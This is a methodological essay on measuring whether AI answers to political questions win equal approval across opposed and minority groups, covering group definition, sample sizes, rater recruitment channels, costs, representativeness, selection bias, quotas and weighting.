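Suppose a country's government and opposition disagree about whether state schools should teach only in the national language. Government supporters rate an AI answer 0.66. Among opposition supporters, the 80% who speak the national language rate it 0.70, and the 20% who speak a minority language rate it 0.30. Their average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. The answer looks balanced because the two blocs differ by only 0.04, although the minority-language speakers, whose schools are at stake, reject it.

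An evaluator can treat the minority as a third group and rate each answer by either the lowest score any group gives it, which is the maximin rule, or the largest approval gap between any two groups. For this answer, the lowest score is 0.30. The largest gap is 0.40, between the two halves of the opposition, and comparing government with opposition would not reveal it.

The table adds two rewrites of the answer.

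| | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supporters | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Opposition, national language | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Opposition, minority language | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Opposition average | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gap between the two blocs | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Lowest group score | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap between groups | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

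With two blocs, the original wins easily because both prefer it to either rewrite, which makes it the only answer on the Pareto frontier. With three groups, all three answers are on the frontier because the minority likes the original least. Rewrite 1 then wins under the lowest-score rule, and Rewrite 2 wins under the largest-gap rule.

Rewrite 1 seems the better choice. It scores 0.14 and 0.06 higher than Rewrite 2 with the two larger groups and only 0.01 lower with the minority. The largest-gap rule with three groups, like the smallest-gap rule with two, can sacrifice a lot of approval for a little more equality. An evaluator choosing one rule should probably use the lowest score to pick the answer and publish the largest gap beside it.

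Stray and colleagues argue that equal approval helps minorities, because a small side's approval counts as much as a large side's. This is true only if the test treats the minority as its own side. In the two-bloc version of the schools example, a minority-language speaker's approval counts no more than any other opposition voter's.

Separate scores need enough raters in each group. If 200 people rate the answer, half from each bloc, a proportional sample includes only 20 minority-language speakers. Suppose ratings within a group typically vary by about one step on the five-point scale, a standard deviation of 0.25. The margin of error for 20 raters is then 1.96 × 0.25 / √20, or about 0.11 either way. A sample that size can detect a score as low as 0.30, but it can't distinguish mild approval at 0.55 from mild disapproval at 0.45. With 100 minority raters, the margin falls to 0.05. Even a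 test as large as PARETO could have too few readings from a group this size, about 19 of the 93 or so it has per side for each kind of answer on each issue.

Oversampling means recruiting a small group in a larger proportion than its share of the population. An evaluator who oversamples needs to correct for it when also reporting an average for the whole bloc. If the opposition sample has 100 speakers of each language, its unweighted average is 0.50, and the gap with the government's supporters appears to be 0.16. Weighting the two language groups back to 80% and 20% returns the average to 0.62.

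More groups also mean more chances for an extreme score to arise by luck. Suppose six groups would all rate an answer 0.62 if everyone took part. With 25 raters in each group, the lowest measured score would average about 0.56, and the gap between the highest and lowest would average about 0.13. An evaluator could easily report that one group is unhappy when none is. With 400 raters in each group, the false gap shrinks to about 0.03. Evaluators should choose a small number of groups in advance, and should take a second sample before acting on a worrying score from a small group.

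The lowest-score rule also gives great power to each group included in the test, since one dissatisfied group can make an answer fail even if everyone else likes it. Proportionally representative clustering wouldn't settle which groups to include here. It guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people, where n is the sample size and k is the number of sides the evaluator asks for. The minority-language speakers are 10% of the sample, so they would have a guarantee only if the evaluator asked for ten or more sides. Including them in a three-group test requires another justification, such as a history of conflict or evidence that the policy affects them most.

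The number of groups affects the answer as well as the score. Stray and colleagues warn that covering every position would make answers overwhelmingly long. A typical PARETO answer has 150 words, so six groups would get 25 words each, barely enough for one argument. Readers might then approve less of a six-sided answer than of a two-sided one, even if both were equally fair.

### How studies beyond the US frame grouped people

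Several large projects have collected reactions to AI text from people outside the United States. Some only recruited more diverse raters, while others checked whether people who disagree accept the same text.

Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The range of raters was unusually wide for its time, but the average was only 20 people per country. It was lower outside Britain and the United States, because the team recruited larger samples in those two countries to match the census. PRISM measured diversity rather than approval across opposed groups. As Stray and colleagues point out, each participant wrote their own prompts, so there is no shared set of answers for two sides to rate. The dataset also lacks the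 participants' positions on issues, so nobody can sort them into sides afterward.

The Community Alignment dataset has far more data from fewer countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli, Jusko and colleagues (2026) collected almost 200,000 comparisons of AI replies from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also surveyed 15,000 people across five countries and found that human preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 models did. This dataset too measures diversity, such as how French and Indian raters differ. But according to Stray and colleagues, it has no political prompts, so it can't show whether opposed groups within France or India approve of the same political answer.

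*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in Britain with 5,734 participants, using an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups wrote down their opinions on a social or political question, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants criticized the draft, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the team repeated the finding in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK.

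These participants judged a shared text despite disagreeing about the issue, but each group was a handful of people in a discussion rather than one party to a national dispute. The main result is how often participants preferred the AI's statement, so a majority could produce a good result by itself. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. That is encouraging, but a statement can include the minority's views without winning the minority's approval. The experiments therefore measured approval among people who disagreed, but did not define success as equal approval from two opposed sides.

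Only one of the four projects sought approval from both sides of a named conflict. Konya, Thorburn, Almasri and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace from April to July 2024. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Language models helped turn their contributions into joint statements, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements.

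This is real agreement across groups, and it is impressive a few months into a war. But the raters were peacebuilders who had already chosen to work for peace with people on the other side. The Israeli and Palestinian publics would almost certainly agree less, so the sample from each side is heavily skewed. The skew did not matter for the project, which aimed to find out what peacebuilders jointly wanted to tell world leaders. It would matter a great deal if someone used the same raters to certify that a chatbot's answers are acceptable to Israelis and Palestinians.

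A two-sided score can also hide a small group's disagreement here, as it did in the schools example. With 84% agreement on a side of 50 people, eight can disagree, and those eight could be every participant from Gaza. An evaluator who uses this design should report each community's agreement separately, or at least check that the dissenters don't all come from one community.

### What the platforms can supply

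Evaluators who know which groups to compare may still be unable to recruit them. *Pushback in a Haystack*, published in October 2026, recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese on Prolific. On average, the Chinese speakers had the most education and the English speakers the least. The team tried to balance the samples by education, but Prolific had too few Chinese-language participants to make this practical at scale.

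The study measured whether people noticed a model's corrections, not whether opposed groups approved of its outputs, but it shows how an uneven supply of raters can make a comparison hard to interpret. Only blunt corrections reliably changed the beliefs of English and German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the false statement and then corrected it indirectly had a significant effect. The samples also differed in education, so the study cannot show that language or culture alone caused the contrast.

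The recruitment rules narrowed the pool further. Everyone received the task instructions in English, and only the statements and AI replies appeared in the other languages. People who read only Chinese could hardly have taken part, and their politics may well differ from those of people comfortable enough in English to work on an international platform. The team also asked Chinese speakers to copy out a line of Tang dynasty poetry by hand, because earlier researchers had reported many bots posing as Chinese speakers, and removed one person whose handwriting was AI-generated.

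*Pushback in a Haystack* limited its English speakers to US residents but set no location filter for the other two languages. That is reasonable when participants are scarce and the questions are about astronomy or statistics, but in a political test it could combine the groups that the evaluator wants to compare. A pool of Chinese speakers might include people from mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore and Canada, and their average reaction to an answer about Taiwan's status would describe none of these groups. Adding a location filter would fix this but leave even fewer people to recruit.

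These limits are more severe when a country has several groups. A test with 100 raters from each of three groups needs 300 people from one country, sorted by a trait such as religion or region, which the platform may not have collected. If the platform can't supply them, the evaluator can recruit through a local survey company or through a civil society network, as Konya and colleagues did. These channels reach different kinds of people, so a difference between two countries' scores may partly reflect differences in recruitment.

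If suitable raters can't be found for one of the groups, the test has no result for that group. Substituting emigrants who speak the same language would produce a misleading result.

### Comparing countries with different groups

One objection to local categories is that they make countries impossible to compare, whereas a liberal-conservative question would at least be the same everywhere. If Belgium's raters are grouped as Dutch and French speakers and Brazil's as supporters of rival political camps, a gap of 0.08 between groups in one country and 0.05 in the other may seem unrelated.

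The same words would still refer to different people in different countries, as "liberal" does in Australia and the United States. An evaluator can hold the procedure constant instead. Political scientists already compare how proportional elections are in countries with entirely different parties by applying one formula to each country's votes and seats. For an approval test, a common procedure would fix how the evaluator selects disputes, how large a group must be to count, how many raters each group needs, which statement they rate and how the evaluator combines the scores.

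PARETO offers a starting point because its basic labels for the sides of each issue are "for" and "against." The paper expresses hope that the approach will be used in other countries. It suggests finding disputes from data instead of choosing them by hand, citing Teney, Pietrantuono and Wolfram (2024), whose *What Polarizes Citizens?* examined 817 survey items in Germany. That study used a non-random online panel, so the choice of pool can influence which disputes an evaluator finds, even before anyone rates an answer.

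Raw scores from different countries are not fully comparable, even when the tests follow the same procedure. People in some countries use the top of a rating scale more freely than people in others, and the lowest group score tends to be lower in a test with six groups than in a test with two. It is safer to compare a model's answer with the best answer tested in the same country. Suppose the lowest group score for a model's default answer is 0.52 in one country, where the best answer reaches 0.60, and 0.44 in another, where the best reaches 0.48. The model scores higher in the first country, but by this measure it has more room to improve there, because it falls 0.08 short of the best answer, compared with 0.04 in the second.

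## Choosing where to recruit raters

Once an evaluator has defined the sides, they have to recruit raters from each. In the United States the main channels are crowdwork platforms, survey marketplaces, volunteers (including a product's own users) and probability panels. All except the probability panels supply opt-in samples. These opt-in channels attract different people, and a conservative recruited through one may rate an AI answer differently from a conservative recruited through another.

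### How people enter each channel

On a crowdwork platform, people create an account, answer profile questions and choose paid tasks from a list. Prolific, which supplied PARETO's raters, works this way, as do CloudResearch's Connect and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The evaluator sets the pay and can restrict a task to people who identified as conservative in their profiles. The sample consists of people who do online tasks and happened to be logged in while this one was open. It misses people who have never heard of such sites or don't want to do 15 minutes' work for a few dollars.

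Prolific's active US pool is smaller than it may seem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 101,954 workers, so PARETO's 7,434 raters were equal to about 7% of it. Some of these workers are also very experienced. The 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose Prolific records the study examined had made 712,930 submissions in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Someone who has completed that many studies is probably good at following instructions but is not a typical voter.

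Many older findings about online samples come from MTurk, which made crowdwork popular among researchers, but they no longer describe what an evaluator would get there. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific, with about 50 people on each, and flagged 83.7% of the MTurk group and 8% of the Prolific group for using language models. About 41% of the MTurk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) based that conclusion on workers' responses to pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk."

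Survey marketplaces sell access to people from many other companies' panels. Lucid, now part of Cint, is the one political scientists know best, partly because *Experimental Results Obtained from a New Source of Online Survey Respondents* (Coppock and McClellan, 2018) proposed it as an alternative to MTurk. According to slides from the National Academies (2024), some people belong to a standing panel, while others click on a banner ad or an offer in a mobile app, and software called a router then sends each person to a survey. The marketplace can fill quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, race and region, so that the sample resembles the country's population in those respects.

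Routers give people less choice about a task's subject than crowdwork platforms do, which is an advantage when testing AI answers. People on a crowdwork platform see a task's title before they accept it, so those who dislike AI can skip anything that mentions a chatbot. An evaluator using such a platform can reduce the problem with a title such as "Read and rate short texts about public issues," and explain the rest of the task on the consent page.

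However, the evaluator often can't tell where marketplace respondents came from. Gallup notes that opt-in companies recruit in different ways and that most share limited information about how they maintain data quality, even when asked. Pew Research Center describes bogus respondents as one of the most urgent problems in online opt-in polling (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026).

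Volunteers cost little or nothing. An AI company can ask its own users to rate outputs, and a researcher can post a link on a forum. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of how people judge chatbots, recruited respondents through professional networks and online communities, mostly Reddit forums about AI and productivity tools. It received 388 responses, mainly from technology professionals and students, and only 180 people completed every section.

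Recruiting a product's own users leaves out everyone who doesn't use it. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of US adults under 30 used ChatGPT at least sometimes in February 2026, but only 19% of those aged 65 or over did. The people left out include those who tried the product and quit. If some conservatives quit because its political answers annoyed them, the conservatives who remain will approve of its answers more than conservatives in general would. The company will then measure a smaller approval gap between conservatives and liberals than it would have if those users had stayed.

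Since 2018, Pew Research Center has recruited for its own probability panel by drawing home addresses at random. KnowledgePanel, AmeriSpeak and the SSRS Opinion Panel are also probability panels. These panels can include people who would never look for paid surveys, but most of the people they invite don't take part. In one Pew survey of 5,119 adults, the cumulative response rate was 3%, accounting for refusals at recruitment and members who dropped out. In the same survey, 189 people answered by telephone. An approval test would have to leave out telephone respondents or have an interviewer read each 150-word answer aloud, which is rather different from reading it on a screen.

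### What a usable rater costs

The price per usable response matters more than the price per response. To calculate it, divide the price per response by the share of responses that are usable. At $1.50 per response with half of them usable, each usable response costs $3.00. At $2.50 per response with 95% usable, each costs $2.63.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared what several suppliers cost per high-quality respondent. They counted people as high quality if they gave meaningful responses, judging this by evidence such as whether they passed attention checks, followed instructions and worked slowly enough to have read the questions. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 through Qualtrics, a survey software company that also supplies respondents. At those rates, 2,000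 good raters would cost $3,800 on Prolific and $16,340 through Qualtrics. Prices have changed since then and a longer task would cost more, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. Undergraduates cost nothing but took the longest to recruit.

Gordon, Rothschild, Affonso and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer and larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. Companies with their own members supplied the best data, followed by hybrid companies and then marketplaces. The companies with their own members charged more per response but cost the least per response that met a quality threshold.

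Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* identifies Gordon as a staff researcher at Prolific, the kind of company that the new result favors. OConnel and colleagues (2025) point out that Prolific funded two earlier studies that favored it, and that CloudResearch sponsored a paper that favored its own tool for vetting MTurk workers. The new result is probably right about attentive raters, since it fits the price advantage in the 2023 figures, but an evaluator might reasonably discount the size of the difference.

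Evaluators who want quotas on education and income as well as age and sex can pay a traditional survey company. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of a study that used both Prolific and the survey company Ipsos, one commenter estimated that the opt-in sample from Ipsos cost about 40–50% more than the Prolific sample and took perhaps twice as long. The National Academies slides describe the cost of probability panels only as "relatively high," so an evaluator considering one needs a quote for the actual questionnaire.

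### Nine opt-in sources compared

None of these prices reflects whether raters resemble the rest of their side. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro, Druckman, Berinsky and colleagues, 2026), with 13,053 respondents, is the most thorough comparison of opt-in sources on both counts. The details about each platform below come from a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, so anyone about to spend money based on one of them should check it in the paper first.

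The team gave the same questionnaire to people from every source between June 2022 and November 2023. The sources included Prolific and Connect (each with and without demographic quotas), Lucid, MTurk, MTurk with CloudResearch's vetting, and a survey panel called Forthright.

- Response validity is whether people answered with care and honesty. The team combined seven attention checks, a task that required effort, a question about honesty, and records of who rushed or dropped out.
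- Representativeness is how closely the sample matched the population. The benchmark was the 2020 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. For each characteristic or attitude, the team took the difference between sample and benchmark, ignored the sign, and added the differences up. It did this for everyone and separately by party.
- Professionalism is how many studies people take, how often they take them, and on what kind of device.

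Respondents in the more representative samples tended to give less valid responses. Lucid and Forthright, which rely on quotas, came closest to the benchmark on both political attitudes and the characteristics that the quotas covered. But Lucid was in the lowest of three tiers for response validity, along with MTurk, and Forthright was in the middle. Prolific and Connect were in the top tier.

Phone use seems a likelier cause of careless responses than quotas. Prolific and Connect stayed in the top tier with or without quotas, while about 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a mobile device, compared with under 10% elsewhere. An approval test asks people to read several long answers, so phone use could matter more than it would in an ordinary poll. Experienced survey-takers also gave more valid responses, but they were more common in the less representative samples.

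The team also found that an easy step, adding two attention checks near the start of the survey, raised average validity from 0.771 to 0.822 without appreciably harming representativeness. The samples that began lowest gained the most. Stricter filtering affected Lucid's sample more than the others. An evaluator who wants the wider reach of a quota-based source can therefore use these checks to reduce careless responses, although they would not make Lucid's data as good as Prolific's.

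Every source's results were further from the benchmark for Republicans, and on attitudes to gun control, one of PARETO's 20 issues. The skew is therefore probably larger among conservative raters, so it could distort the gap in approval between groups as well as the level of approval. The surveys were run two or three years after the 2020 benchmark, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion, but that would not explain why some sources came closer than others.

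The other result comes from an experiment inside the questionnaire. People answer differently about government spending on "welfare" than about spending on the "poor," and this difference appeared in every sample. Only the more representative samples showed how far it varied by party, race and age. Weighting the others recovered the average effect but not the differences between groups, which are mostly what a cross-group approval test is about. An evaluator using a crowdwork sample can be fairly confident in a finding that both sides prefer the balanced answer, but should be more careful with a finding that they prefer it by the same amount, because a narrow pool can hide differences in how strongly each side prefers it.

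### Within-side skew

People who do paid online work are unrepresentative of their own political side as well as of the country. Conservatives who do it may be younger, better educated, more interested in politics or more used to AI than other conservatives, and a quota for conservatives doesn't correct these differences.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) recruited 179 Republicans on Prolific in April 2025 to rate opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, some of which an AI model had softened. Of these raters, 82% reported having at least a bachelor's degree (39.1% a bachelor's and 43.0% a graduate or professional degree), compared with 33.6% of all US adults, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The share among Republicans is unlikely to be higher than 33.6%, because graduates have leaned Democratic in recent elections.

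The study's filters may account for some of the difference. Feroz and Kunst accepted only people with an approval rate of 99–100% on past work and between 50 and 10,000 completed tasks, and they balanced the sample by gender. The first two filters are sensible precautions against careless or automated responses, but they favor people who are good at tests and paperwork. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recruited 1,510 Americans on Prolific to match the country on gender, race and age, yet 58.7% of them had a four-year degree. A well-educated sample is therefore normal for Prolific, but 82% is extreme even there.

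The high share of graduates among the Republicans may also have been partly due to when they were recruited, since Feroz and Kunst collected these responses within about 16 hours. In July they applied the same quality filters to a new sample of 186 Republicans and 181 Democrats, and 67% of the combined group had a degree. If 82% of the Republicans had again been graduates, only about 52% of the Democrats could have been, which seems unlikely. The Republicans a platform supplies in April may differ from those it supplies in July, so an evaluator should spread recruitment over several days and report education separately for each side.

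Almost 30% of the Republicans in the April sample identified as Black, more than twice the share in the whole US population, although Black Americans mostly vote Democratic. Prolific may attract unusual Republicans, or some workers may have misstated their party or race. The nine-source comparison also raises the possibility of misstatement for the less representative samples. If some workers misstated their party, the sample would differ from actual Republicans because it includes people who aren't Republicans.

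Suppose conservative graduates rate every answer 0.10 higher than other conservatives. If graduates are 82% of the conservative recruits but 34% of all conservatives, the conservative approval score is 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.048 too high. An error of about 0.035 would be enough to change the maximum equal approval answer on PARETO's averages. If 59% of the recruits are graduates, the error is 0.025, which changes the gap but not the winning answer. Nobody has shown that graduates rate AI answers more generously. They could equally be harsher, which would make the score too low.

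Few studies report how interested their raters are in politics. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, recruited 331 Germans on Prolific. Of these, 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular website that matches voters to parties, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Their median age was 30, so youth may explain part of the gap. They also leaned left, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). People who enjoy comparing party platforms may well like a balanced answer more than those who find politics tiresome.

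PARETO raised the pay for conservatives late in recruitment, so its later conservative recruits include people whom the original pay had not attracted. Comparing their ratings with those of the earlier conservatives is one way to look for this kind of skew. If the two groups rate the same kinds of answers alike, eagerness for paid studies probably makes little difference. If the later group is less approving, conservatives who never joined may be even less so. The comparison needs no new data if the evaluator has kept the recruitment dates.

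### Whether crowdworkers are friendlier to AI

People who spend hours a week online and are comfortable with chatbots might approve of AI answers more readily than people who avoid chatbots. If this applied equally to both sides, it would inflate approval but not the gap between them.

The most direct comparison is by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In late 2024 they gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option, and 1,099 from Ipsos and other panels. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample, and 16% had no experience with AI, compared with 48% in the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and better educated, and saw less risk in AI. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and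 66% in the Ipsos sample.

Both samples were opt-in, so the study shows that Prolific differs from another commercial source but doesn't show how much it differs from the public. Samples from probability panels are a better guide to that difference. The table compares two probability-panel samples with three opt-in samples. The probability-panel samples come from Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) and an Edison Research survey described in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*. One of the opt-in samples is the 200 Prolific workers in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026).

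| Sample | Channel | Date | Use AI at least weekly | Use AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, Pew Research Center | Probability panel | February 2026 | Not given (49% use it at all) | 24% |
| US adults, PPC Land | Probability panel | May 2026 | 65% | Not given |
| 2,500 workers, Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | July 2026 | 63% (ChatGPT only) | Not given |
| 200 workers, *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* | Prolific | Published May 2026 | 79% | 50% |
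| Volunteers, *Beyond Benchmarks* | Online communities | Late 2025 | Not given | 79.5% |

Judging by daily use, the Prolific workers are about twice as likely as the public to be regular users, and the volunteers are more than three times as likely. The difference is less clear for weekly use. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 63% were weekly users, about the same as the 65% that Edison Research found in the general public two months earlier. The measures differ, since one covers only ChatGPT and the other any AI platform, and 71% of Sehgal and colleagues' sample lived in Britain. But Edison's figure for the public had been 52% in February, so the public may be catching up. A comparison from 2024 could therefore exaggerate how unusual crowdworkers are now.

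People who use AI more also don't necessarily approve of it more. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German research institute GESIS, compared 1,768 people who had clicked on a Facebook or Instagram ad with 800 from a probability sample, all surveyed in 2023. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among the ad recruits. On average, the two groups' answers differed by 37% in relative terms on ChatGPT use, but by only 15% on attitudes to AI. Pauketat and colleagues also found that experience with AI did not reliably explain why the Prolific sample held different attitudes. They doubt that picking Prolific workers with little AI experience would reproduce the Ipsos results.

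Crowdworkers appear to have used AI more than the public and to worry about it somewhat less, but nobody has shown that they rate political answers higher. Heavy users might be stricter because they have seen many bland answers. If daily users did rate answers 0.10 higher, a sample with 50% daily users would overstate approval by 0.026 in a population with 24% daily users, and a sample with 79.5% would overstate it by about 0.056. Errors of this size are large enough to matter for a score of 0.55, but they would not turn rejection into strong approval. Evaluators should ask each rater how often they use chatbots, with the wording of a recent probability survey, and report approval separately for frequent users and everyone else.

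### The case for crowdwork

Despite all this, the Berkeley team's choice of Prolific was reasonable. Its raters pay attention, and only three of the 179 Republicans in Feroz and Kunst's study failed its checks. Evaluators can recruit thousands of people quickly, use stored profile answers to look for people on the scarcer side, and test 1,600 AI answers instead of 20. A smaller test with perfect sampling would have missed most of the variation between questions and issues.

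Experiments on opt-in samples also often give the same average effects as experiments on better samples. Both classic experiments in the nine-source comparison worked on every platform. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* found broadly similar effects among people eager to take surveys and people reluctant to take them. Showing the same raters two versions of an answer is an experiment of this kind. If a rater scores everything generously, the generosity cancels out when the evaluator compares the versions.

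Unrepresentative raters can still help researchers compare edits, as in Feroz and Kunst's study. Its highly educated Republicans may trust MSNBC more or less than other Republicans do, so their average trust ratings are a poor guide to the party's views. But softening individual words made no measurable difference to their trust, whereas a deeper reframing raised Republicans' trust in the headlines by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale in the July sample. Other Republicans would probably also respond more to reframing than to softer words, unless education changes how people react to one kind of edit but not the other.

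Ratings from crowdworkers are most reliable for showing how each side ranks the answers, less reliable for measuring the gap between sides, and least reliable for measuring the level of approval.

### Matching the channel to the claim

A crowdwork platform with its own members is the obvious choice for developing answers. An evaluator testing whether a new instruction makes a model's answers more acceptable to both sides needs many careful readings of many answers, and can tolerate some error in the measured level of acceptance. Prolific and Connect both suit this work. MTurk without vetting is unsuitable for any of the purposes discussed here.

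A quota-based panel or marketplace is better when the main worry is that crowdworkers are too educated or too politically engaged. It is also a good way to check a result first found on Prolific. If both channels give the same winner, the usual objections to either one are much weaker. The evaluator should put two attention checks near the start, keep the task short enough for a phone, and ask the supplier where its respondents come from. Forthright looks like a better starting point than Lucid because it came about as close to the benchmark and produced more valid responses.

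Anyone publishing a claim about Americans, such as "most conservatives accept this model's answers on immigration," should pay for a probability panel. Because panels are expensive, the evaluator will have to choose a few answers to test. If 1,030 people, the number in the Edison survey, each rated four answers, they would produce 4,120 ratings. That is fewer than three per answer for PARETO's 1,600 answers, but 206 per answer for a set of 20, or about 103 from each side if the sides are equal in size. An evaluator can use crowdworkers to select the answers that the panel will rate.

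A product's own users are the right raters when the claim is about them. A company that wants to know whether its conservative and liberal customers are equally satisfied can learn more from those customers than from an outside panel. It should describe the result as approval among its users, though, because about half of US adults didn't use a chatbot in early 2026.

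## Setting quotas and weights

A party quota fixes how many raters each side has. It doesn't make those raters resemble the rest of their side.

Suppose 30% of a party's members have degrees and rate an answer 0.70, while the rest rate it 0.50. The whole party's approval score would be 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56. An evaluator fills a quota of 100 party members through a platform, but 60 of them are graduates, so the measured score is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. Recruiting 1,000 members in the same way would narrow the margin of error but still give 0.62.

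Suppose 60% of the other party's members have degrees, as do 60 of its 100 raters. Its measured score of 0.70 is correct. The true approval gap is 0.14, but the test reports 0.08. Both samples contain 60 graduates, but only this party's sample has the same share of graduates as its membership.

### The selection-bias formula

Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives a formula for this kind of error. Each member of a side has some chance ρ of taking part and would give some rating Y. The bias of the side's average is approximately

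bias = Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

where ρ̄ is the average chance of taking part. The covariance on top is positive if people who are more likely to take part also tend to give higher ratings, and zero if the two are unrelated.

In the example, suppose graduates have a 7% chance of taking part and other members have a 2% chance. The average chance is 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.035. The covariance is the average of ρ × Y minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.0217 − 0.035 × 0.56 = 0.0021. Dividing the covariance by the average chance gives a bias of 0.06, the difference between 0.62 and 0.56.

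The bias disappears if everyone is equally likely to take part, or if the chance of taking part is unrelated to the rating. Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, adds that the bias grows as the average chance of taking part falls, but this assumes the chances stay equally spread out. If the chances fell tenfold, to 0.7% for graduates and 0.2% for non-graduates, the bias would still be 0.06, because graduates would still be 3.5 times as likely to take part. A small platform is therefore not necessarily more biased than a large one.

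Low participation leaves more room for error. In Bethlehem's example, about 170,000 of 12.8 million Dutch adults completed a web survey. Its worst-case bias was 8.6 standard deviations of the answers, compared with 0.65 for a probability survey with a 70% response rate. If approval ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, a bias of 8.6 standard deviations would be more than twice the length of the scale, so this limit doesn't rule out any possible bias. An evaluator can use the formula to identify what to look for, but not to tell how large the error is.

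Party quotas don't correct for people who take part because of how they mean to vote. In 2005, more than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch book of the year, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that wasn't among the nominees. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for the translation, and many people took part in order to vote for it. An approval test with a public link could be skewed the same way if one side's activists shared it. The activists would still count toward their party's quota, since they do belong to the party.

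### When the errors cancel

The measured gap between sides A and B is the true gap plus the difference between their biases:

measured gap = (A − B) + (bias of A − bias of B)

Equal biases therefore cancel in the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates, but each rate is still biased. Giving the two samples the same make-up doesn't make the biases equal, as the example with 60 graduates on each side showed.

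Adding a separate education quota may not help either. Across the two parties, 45% of members have degrees, so the evaluator asks for 100 raters from each party and 90 graduates in total. The right sample has 30 graduates from the first party and 60 from the second, but 60 from the first and 30 from the second also fills every quota. If graduates in the second party also rate the answer 0.20 higher than other members do, the scores become 0.62 and 0.64. The gap is 0.02 instead of 0.14, even though the sample matches the population on both party and education.

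The solution is to set the education quota inside each party, with 30 graduates and 70 others from the first and 60 graduates and 40 others from the second. Survey researchers call these interlocking quotas. They become hard to fill as the evaluator adds traits, and they still cover only the traits on the list. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a 2026 paper that proposes training AI models on the preferences of demographically balanced panels, calls quotas imperfect proxies for values and warns that its panels may still miss important viewpoints.

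### What weighting costs

An evaluator who already has the lopsided sample can weight it. Each group's weight is its share of the side divided by its share of the sample. In the first party, graduates get 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 and the others get 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75. The 60 graduates then count as 30 people and the other 40 raters count as 70. The score becomes (30 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.56, which returns the gap to 0.14.

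The score is now less precise, because it depends heavily on 40 people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average. To estimate it, square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (60 × 0.5² + 40 × 1.75²) = 10,000 / 137.5 ≈ 73

After weighting, the 100 raters provide about as much information as 73 unweighted raters would. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error grows from 0.049 to 0.057, a small increase compared with the error of 0.06 that weighting removes.

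Weighting sometimes makes the score less accurate. If graduates rated the answer only 0.03 higher than other members, the unweighted score would be off by 0.009. With 100 raters, weighting would add more noise than it removed bias, but with 1,000 raters there would be much less noise and weighting would be worthwhile.

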